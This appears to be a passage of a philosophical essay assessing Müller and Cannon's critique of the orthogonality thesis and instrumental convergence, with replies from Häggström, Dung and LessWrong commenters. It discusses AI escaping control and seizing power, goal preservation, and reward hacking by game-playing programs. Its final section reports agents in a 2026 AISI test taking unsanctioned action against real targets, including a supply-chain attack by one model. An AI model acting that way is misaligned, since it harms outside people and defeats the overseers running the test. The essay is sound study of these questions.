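Cannon posted the paper on LessWrong when it came out and asked readers to find what the two of them had missed. Müller answered many of the comments under the name VCM.

One commenter read the first premise as stating that superintelligent AI would definitely be out of control, and pointed out that most people who worry about the risk believe only that it could be. Müller confirmed that "definitely" was the intended meaning, and conceded that "perhaps that is not required, so the argument has a different shape." This is a bigger concession than it sounds, because a risk does not have to be a certainty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people build a superintelligence, a 20% chance that they then lose control of it, and a 30% chance that its goals would in that case lead to extinction. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%.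 Making the loss of control certain would raise this to 15%, but 3% is already a very serious risk.

The weaker premise still leaves "intelligence" ambiguous, because it does not specify what kind of intelligence a system needs in order to have a 20% chance of escaping. But it lowers the requirement, since a system that is excellent at hacking and persuasion and mediocre at everything else might have that chance.

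The second premise is also stronger than it needs to be. Bostrom's wording includes the qualifiers "more or less" and "in principle". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates two easily confused claims. One is that very few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible. The other is that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. The first is much easier to defend, but it does not show how likely harm is.

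An argument for risk therefore needs some reason to think harmful goals are likely enough, but it doesn't need every goal to be possible. If high intelligence ruled out paperclip maximising and half of all other harmful goals, the remaining half could still be a serious danger. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the case in roughly this form before looking for weaknesses in it. Her version starts from the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, for instance because goal-directed systems are economically valuable, and depends on their goals probably being bad. Arguing from likelihood has its own problems. Several theorems are meant to make instrumental convergence precise by showing that artificial agents would tend to seek power, but the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading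 ones face five challenges.

Müller was open to an argument of this kind. He wondered on LessWrong whether a valid version might involve a "sufficient probability" of high risk from instrumental intelligence, and said he would settle for a valid argument with decent inductive support for its premises. He also wrote out a more formal version: if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of control and can have any goals, then there is existential risk; there is such a prospect; so there is existential risk. This argument is valid, and the remaining doubt is whether one system could meet both conditions. The charge of fallacy has therefore become a more ordinary disagreement about a premise, which can reasonably be answered with a probability.

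### Can a system plan widely and leave its goal alone?

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learner, seems to meet both conditions. At each step it considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as able to learn any computable environment, so its frame has no fixed limit. They also find something like an awareness of death in AIXI. The probabilities it gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as its estimate of the chance that it is about to die, which would be 2% if the probabilities added up to 0.98. Yet the reward comes from outside, and AIXI does not evaluate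 whether it is worth pursuing.

A commenter on LessWrong offered AIXItl, a bounded version of AIXI, as a counterexample to the whole paper, which the commenter took to claim that a system with wide-ranging intelligence cannot keep a narrow goal. Müller replied only that he did not recognise the paper in this description. Someone else answered that AIXI cannot show that a system can reason about its goals and keep them, because it does not reason about goals at all. Müller added that the paper already says this, and he and Cannon do note in it that AIXI and similar systems have no way to revise the reward.

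They can use that answer to defend what they say about general intelligence, but not their claim about instrumental intelligence, which is that a system able to widen its frame far enough to be dangerous would also be able to reflect on its goals. AIXI has the widest possible frame but cannot reflect on its goals, so at least in theory a system can have the first ability without the second.

It is less clear how much this matters for real machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that finite computation cannot even approximate AIXI, although it can approximate a slightly suboptimal version. AIXItl is computable but would need far more computing power than anyone could ever have. *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that AIXItl also assumes that its outputs do not change its own source code. It would therefore be badly equipped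 to protect the computer it runs on. AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that the combination is inconceivable, but it does not settle whether anyone could build such a machine.

Another commenter thought a purely instrumental superintelligence was feasible and argued that it could set off an intelligence explosion by modifying itself to achieve its goal better. Müller answered that such an intelligence "would be very limited". He said that generality comes in degrees, and that a system seems to need a fairly high degree of it to pose an existential risk, but that so high a degree would exclude orthogonality. The claim about risk is plausible, since a program that can only play Go cannot seize anything, but Müller gave no further argument for the disputed claim that such generality excludes orthogonality. He later added that people who rely on instrumental intelligence tend to imagine themselves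 inside the machine with a strange utility function, and that they should give a more detailed account of how the machines people actually build would behave. This is a fair demand, and it applies equally to anyone who predicts that capable machines will reflect on their goals because people do.

Müller and Cannon allow that there may be a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence, through kinds that permit some widening of frames, to unlimited consideration of goals. They mention that a "middle way" in design may be possible but do not develop the idea. The standard argument needs only one point on that continuum where a system is general enough to plan against people but does not revise its final goal. To rule out every such point, Müller and Cannon would have to show that a system can keep a pointless goal only if it has a blind spot that also makes it worse at planning. Arbital's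 *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article defending the thesis, names this as a condition under which the thesis would be false. The lists for AlphaGo+++ make such a connection seem natural but do not establish it.

Their question about how a system would leave its frame has also become easier to answer since 2021. It was a good question about AlphaZero, which trained only on board games. But Müller himself writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that developers now train models on essentially all available data, and such a model has information about electricity, money and people from the start.

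### "As yet" no sound argument

Müller and Cannon conclude that there is, "as yet", no sound argument for existential risk from AI. They do not deny existential risk from AI or existential risk in general, as Müller repeated on LessWrong. They admit that they could well be wrong somewhere or may have missed a good argument, and they think the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

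They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that this may be a catastrophic risk. They distinguish this risk from the standard story because it involves neither general superintelligence nor a singularity, and they think the control problem would then be very different. The distinction is hard to maintain. A paperclip maximiser is a badly designed instrumental AI, and the people who warn about it have never said that it needs anything more than skill at getting paperclips. If an instrumental system can cause a catastrophe, they need a further reason why the damage must stop short of extinction, and the only one they give is that such a system could not leave its frame.

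In the 2026 revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Müller writes that he and Cannon have argued that orthogonality and instrumental convergence together imply two notions of intelligence, one with moral cognition and one without. This version of the charge drops the singularity claim and so avoids the problem of whether AI must escape control. It is an improvement, because convergence is the part of the standard argument in which a system has to look beyond its task and discover that money or electricity would help. But the charge now depends on a connection between discovering useful means and moral cognition. A burglar who works out that the neighbours are on holiday has discovered a useful means, and may also understand that burglary is wrong.

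## Would a machine that understood ethics change its goals?

The ability to reflect on a harmful goal makes a machine safer only if the machine then replaces that goal with a better one. Müller and Cannon cite human beings as evidence that this can happen. They point out that standard accounts of moral responsibility already assume something similar, since a responsible person has to respond to reasons for and against an action, including moral reasons. They then consider two assumptions that someone might add to rescue the standard argument. One is that there is no right answer for reflection to find, and the other is that a machine could find the right answer and not be motivated to act on it.

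### Relativism and missing motivation

If no goal is better than any other, so that "maximise pain" is as good as "minimise pain", then even the most intelligent system cannot discover that its goal is wrong, because there is no such fact to discover. This relativism comes naturally to anyone who thinks of intelligence as instrumental. On that view, goals can only be compared by how well they serve some further goal, so people who believe they are reflecting on their ultimate goals are mistaken. If relativism is true, orthogonality holds for general intelligence too, and the standard argument works.

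Müller and Cannon think few people would accept the consequences. Someone who warns of human extinction would have to add that it is bad only by their own ethics, that it may be good by someone else's, and that the two of them cannot even discuss who is right. They write that nobody who makes the standard argument has stated this assumption, let alone defended it. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, yet he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. He has a point, because two people who both care about suffering can change each other's minds about what to do without assuming that every possible mind could be persuaded to share their concern.

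The other assumption is that a system might see that its goals are wrong but lack the motivation to change them, much as a weak-willed person knows what is right and does something else. On the Kantian view, a more rational agent would be less prone to this, whereas Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom writes that Hume's view would support the orthogonality thesis but that the thesis does not depend on it. Müller and Cannon respond by asking whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, whether a superintelligence is possible without motivation, and whether such a superintelligence would be an existential risk.

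They add that this assumption would make orthogonality unnecessary. This follows from their unusual reading of the thesis, which they take to deny "any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals". A system that sees that its goals are wrong has reflected on them, so the thesis, read this way, is false of that system. The missing motivation makes the system dangerous, and a defender of the argument could use that as the second premise instead of orthogonality.

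Bostrom's wording supports the opposite conclusion. His thesis is about combinations of intelligence and final goals, and a brilliant system that knows paperclips are worthless but keeps making them is one such combination. The last two questions also fail, because a lack of moral motivation doesn't imply a lack of all motivation. A machine with no goals might well be harmless, but a paperclip maximiser still has the goal of making paperclips. Most of the replies to the paper are about the remaining question of whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation.

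### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways to resist the claim about reflection, and he quickly rejects two of them. In his view, a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do whatever people can. It would also act on any goal it adopted, since in AI research a system's goal is whatever it acts towards. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goals and thinks this may depend on its design, but he expects it would rarely or never revise them.

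His reason is that a machine needs some criterion to compare goals. A paperclip maximiser might consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It has not changed its goal yet, so "better" still means "leads to more paperclips". Switching would normally lead to fewer, so the machine keeps its goal. This is why Omohundro and Bostrom include keeping one's final goal among the means that nearly every kind of agent would pursue.

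There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip in reach if it refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, if it obeys. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. An agent that judges changes by its present goal will therefore sometimes change that goal, but only when the change serves that goal.

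In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe other cases in which an agent's surroundings would lead it to change its goal. They distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, from a weak one, on which there is some environment for almost every pairing. The cases count only against the strong thesis. They also give little reason to hope for moral progress in machines, since the captor in the paperclip story gets its way by force and would have done so with any other goal.

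The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not look beyond paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is too easy, and he admits later in the paper that it is a little circular. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which his opponents doubt.

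He gives a similar answer about AlphaGo+++, the imaginary Go program that can plan a bank robbery but supposedly cannot think that killing everyone has negative utility. Intelligent agents reject falsehoods, and for this program "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go. Killing everyone without affecting the number of wins has zero utility, so the program is right to reject the claim. If the phrase means more suffering, or more violations of the Ten Commandments, the program can see that the claim is true and still have no reason to care. Häggström suggests that people try out different goals because they are confused about what they want, and that a drug addict who robs his mother comes close to the machine's clarity of purpose. The addict is an odd model, because many addicts wish they did not want the drug, and that is the kind of reflection on goals that the machine is supposed not to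 need.

Häggström then describes the "Moral Realism Tall Order", a set of three claims that would together defeat his argument. They are that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that learns them must act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. If they were true, the paperclip maximiser would give up paperclips, but people might still not survive. If only pleasure mattered, a superintelligence would have reason to turn human bodies into whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom considered this possibility and suggested a compromise in which almost the whole accessible universe is used to produce pleasure and people keep the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon had themselves written that there are some arguments for human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though they do not advocate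 it and think it might not involve harming anyone.

Häggström cannot rule out the Tall Order, so he treats it as a reason to lower the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Someone who gives it a 30% chance of being true should put the risk at 0.7 × 10%, or 7%. Häggström's own estimate of existential risk from AI over the next hundred years is about 10%.

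### Considering a thought without being moved by it

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Müller said readers only had to agree that it was worth considering whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain, not that it is better. He interpreted orthogonality as ruling this out. A commenter replied that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it.

Another commenter illustrated this with a thought experiment. Kidnappers have locked up everyone in the world, including a woman and her children, and have put her into a lifelike simulation in which the other "people" feel nothing. If white wins a game of Go in the simulation, the kidnappers will free everyone, but if black wins, they will torture everyone forever. The woman would bribe whoever was playing black, seize power if it helped, and kill any simulated person who might find a good move for black.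 She could consider every moral thought that Müller and Cannon list and still do all this, and she would find it absurd to think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

The story illustrates single-mindedness well, but the woman is single-minded for moral reasons. She ignores the simulated people's pain because she believes they feel none, whereas a Go program would have to ignore pain it knew to be real. The commenter anticipated this objection, explaining that the strange beliefs are there to help human readers, who care about other people, and that a real Go maximiser would care about suffering no more than a player of the video game Breakout cares about the coloured blocks. That may be so, but the commenter is now just asserting that a machine can understand suffering without caring about it, and the story no longer supports that claim.

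The same commenter also made a simpler point that does not depend on any theory of motivation. A machine focused on Go might not reflect on ethics until 30 million years after it had destroyed all life, and only then realise that Go did not matter. Anyone who relies on reflection to prevent a catastrophe has to show that the machine would reflect early enough.

Someone can also believe in objective morality and accept the orthogonality thesis. One commenter, a convinced moral realist, did so because the thesis is about which goals an intelligent system can have, not which ethical beliefs. A paperclip maximiser could know that making paperclips was wrong and keep making them. In Häggström's terms, this commenter accepted that there are moral truths and that a machine could learn them, but not that it would have to act on them.

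Another example is an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become steadily more intelligent. If each prefers one country because of their history and not because of an argument, it is hard to see why greater intelligence would make them agree. The commenter who proposed this example accepted that agents would give up many goals after reflecting on them, and thought that Bostrom's "more or less" allows for this. But someone who rejects orthogonality has to explain why these two would also have to give up their loyalties.

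Häggström describes a similar possibility, which he credits to the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. In this picture, a system that revises its goals moves through a space of possible goals until it settles somewhere. It could settle almost anywhere if orthogonality is true, but it always ends up in the same place if the Tall Order is true. There may also be an intermediate number of resting places, some good for people and some terrible. Designers would then have to find out which are which and start the system close to a good one.

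Müller answered that he and Cannon assume reflection on goals would not give random results. A commenter objected that machines might systematically converge on the view that humans are evil beings who have enslaved them. Müller replied only that the paper was not meant to rule out existential risk. His reply gives no reason to expect that the results would be good as well as systematic.

Müller also wondered whether the standard argument contains a hidden assumption about the nature of moral reasoning. He admitted that he and Cannon had no theory of whether an agent needs a fixed goal to judge anything. This is the most important gap in the exchange, because Häggström assumes that the agent's current final goal plays this role. If people can weigh their deepest goals against each other without relying on a fixed one, perhaps machines can too.

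### Dung on moral judgment and motivation

Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) treats Müller and Cannon's argument as one version of the idea that intelligence and moral thinking belong together. The idea has some appeal. In a summary of the paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. The paper also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion, based on evidence about psychopaths, that people learn to respond to a situation's moral features together with its other features. If so, it might be hard to remove a system's moral abilities without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

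Dung replies that all this concerns moral ability, while orthogonality concerns what a system wants. A superintelligence could write better ethics papers than any human and have no wish to follow them. Like Häggström, Dung thinks a superintelligence would usually have a reason to keep its goal. He gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has a reason to keep this desire, because without it he might join the other side.

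Since people change their final goals, Dung has to explain why machines would be different. One explanation he offers is that human final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not convincing, because hunger strikers starve themselves for a cause. The other is that a machine's goals may come from a process separate from its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, which scores the system's behaviour, and the system learns to get the highest score it can. It can become excellent at this even when the score is a poor measure of what the developers wanted. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points, instead of playing the game as intended.

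These programs became more skilful without evaluating whether the score was a good goal, but they could do little else. So Dung leaves open whether almost any reward function could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence, and whether his reasoning applies to systems trained by other methods.

He also responds to the combination of views behind the Tall Order, a combination many philosophers find attractive. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, moral realists are more likely than others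 to reject internalism.

Dung's main point is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Most internalists accept that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent ethical advice and never feel inclined to follow it. They only deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgments. In the same way, internalism allows for a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine did not sincerely mean what it said, which Dung calls "not comforting."

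Müller and Cannon could answer that such a machine lacks something that people have and is therefore not generally intelligent, but that would change only what we call it. They would do better to develop Railton's hypothesis. If a machine without real moral judgment were also bad at making long plans or predicting people, it might be unable to take control from them. Dung similarly writes that opponents of orthogonality need to show that a system must have particular goals to have, or learn, particular abilities.

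*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attempts an argument along these lines. It rejects the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic, arguing that intelligence evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is plausible for organisms, but developers do not breed AI systems to survive in the wild. The argument also supports only the claim that intelligence comes with some values, which need not be ethical, as with a crocodile that learns what it needs to catch its prey.

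### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Häggström and Dung rely on the claim that a rational agent will tend to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that this claim is false, because an agent that drops a goal does not thereby neglect any goal it has. Suppose that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and that she will lose this desire overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day and does not press it. Southan and colleagues think she is never irrational, because she worked towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second. A critic on LessWrong, who adapted the example from their paper, replied that her mistake was deciding not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and knew that she would not get one.

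Whether an agent has reason to protect its values depends largely on how it evaluates the future. Here V₀ stands for the agent's present values, Vₜ for its values at a later time t, and sₜ for the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximises the sum of V₀(sₜ) over all future times judges the whole future by its present values, so it has a strong reason to protect them. An agent that maximises the sum of Vₜ(sₜ) judges each moment by the values it will have then, so it has no such reason and would even do well to switch to values that are very easy to satisfy. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion thought that AI systems worth worrying about would maximise the V₀ sum. Southan replied that the argument was not about particular utility functions. He granted that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons.

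Most of the worry remains despite that concession. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to show that even an agent with randomly selected desires would have a bias towards preserving them. This is weaker than a requirement to preserve them, but an argument about risk does not need the stronger claim. Müller and Cannon would also gain little if Southan and colleagues were right, because an agent that may rationally drop its goal has no more reason to adopt a good one than a bad one. It could just as well change from harmless goals to harmful ones.

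### A test of a present system

In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing their hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet and the institute had switched off some of their safety filters. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why one model, Mythos 5, pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on).

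The attack alone does not show whether the model understood that it was doing harm. If a model called such an attack harmful when asked and carried it out anyway, one could infer that it was able to answer a moral question correctly without letting the answer guide its actions. Even then, it might not have believed that the target was real, and an internalist would deny that its answer was a sincere judgment. The model might also never have considered the question of harm while working on its task. In that case, Müller and Cannon could cite the attack in support of their view, since a system that had reflected might have called it off.
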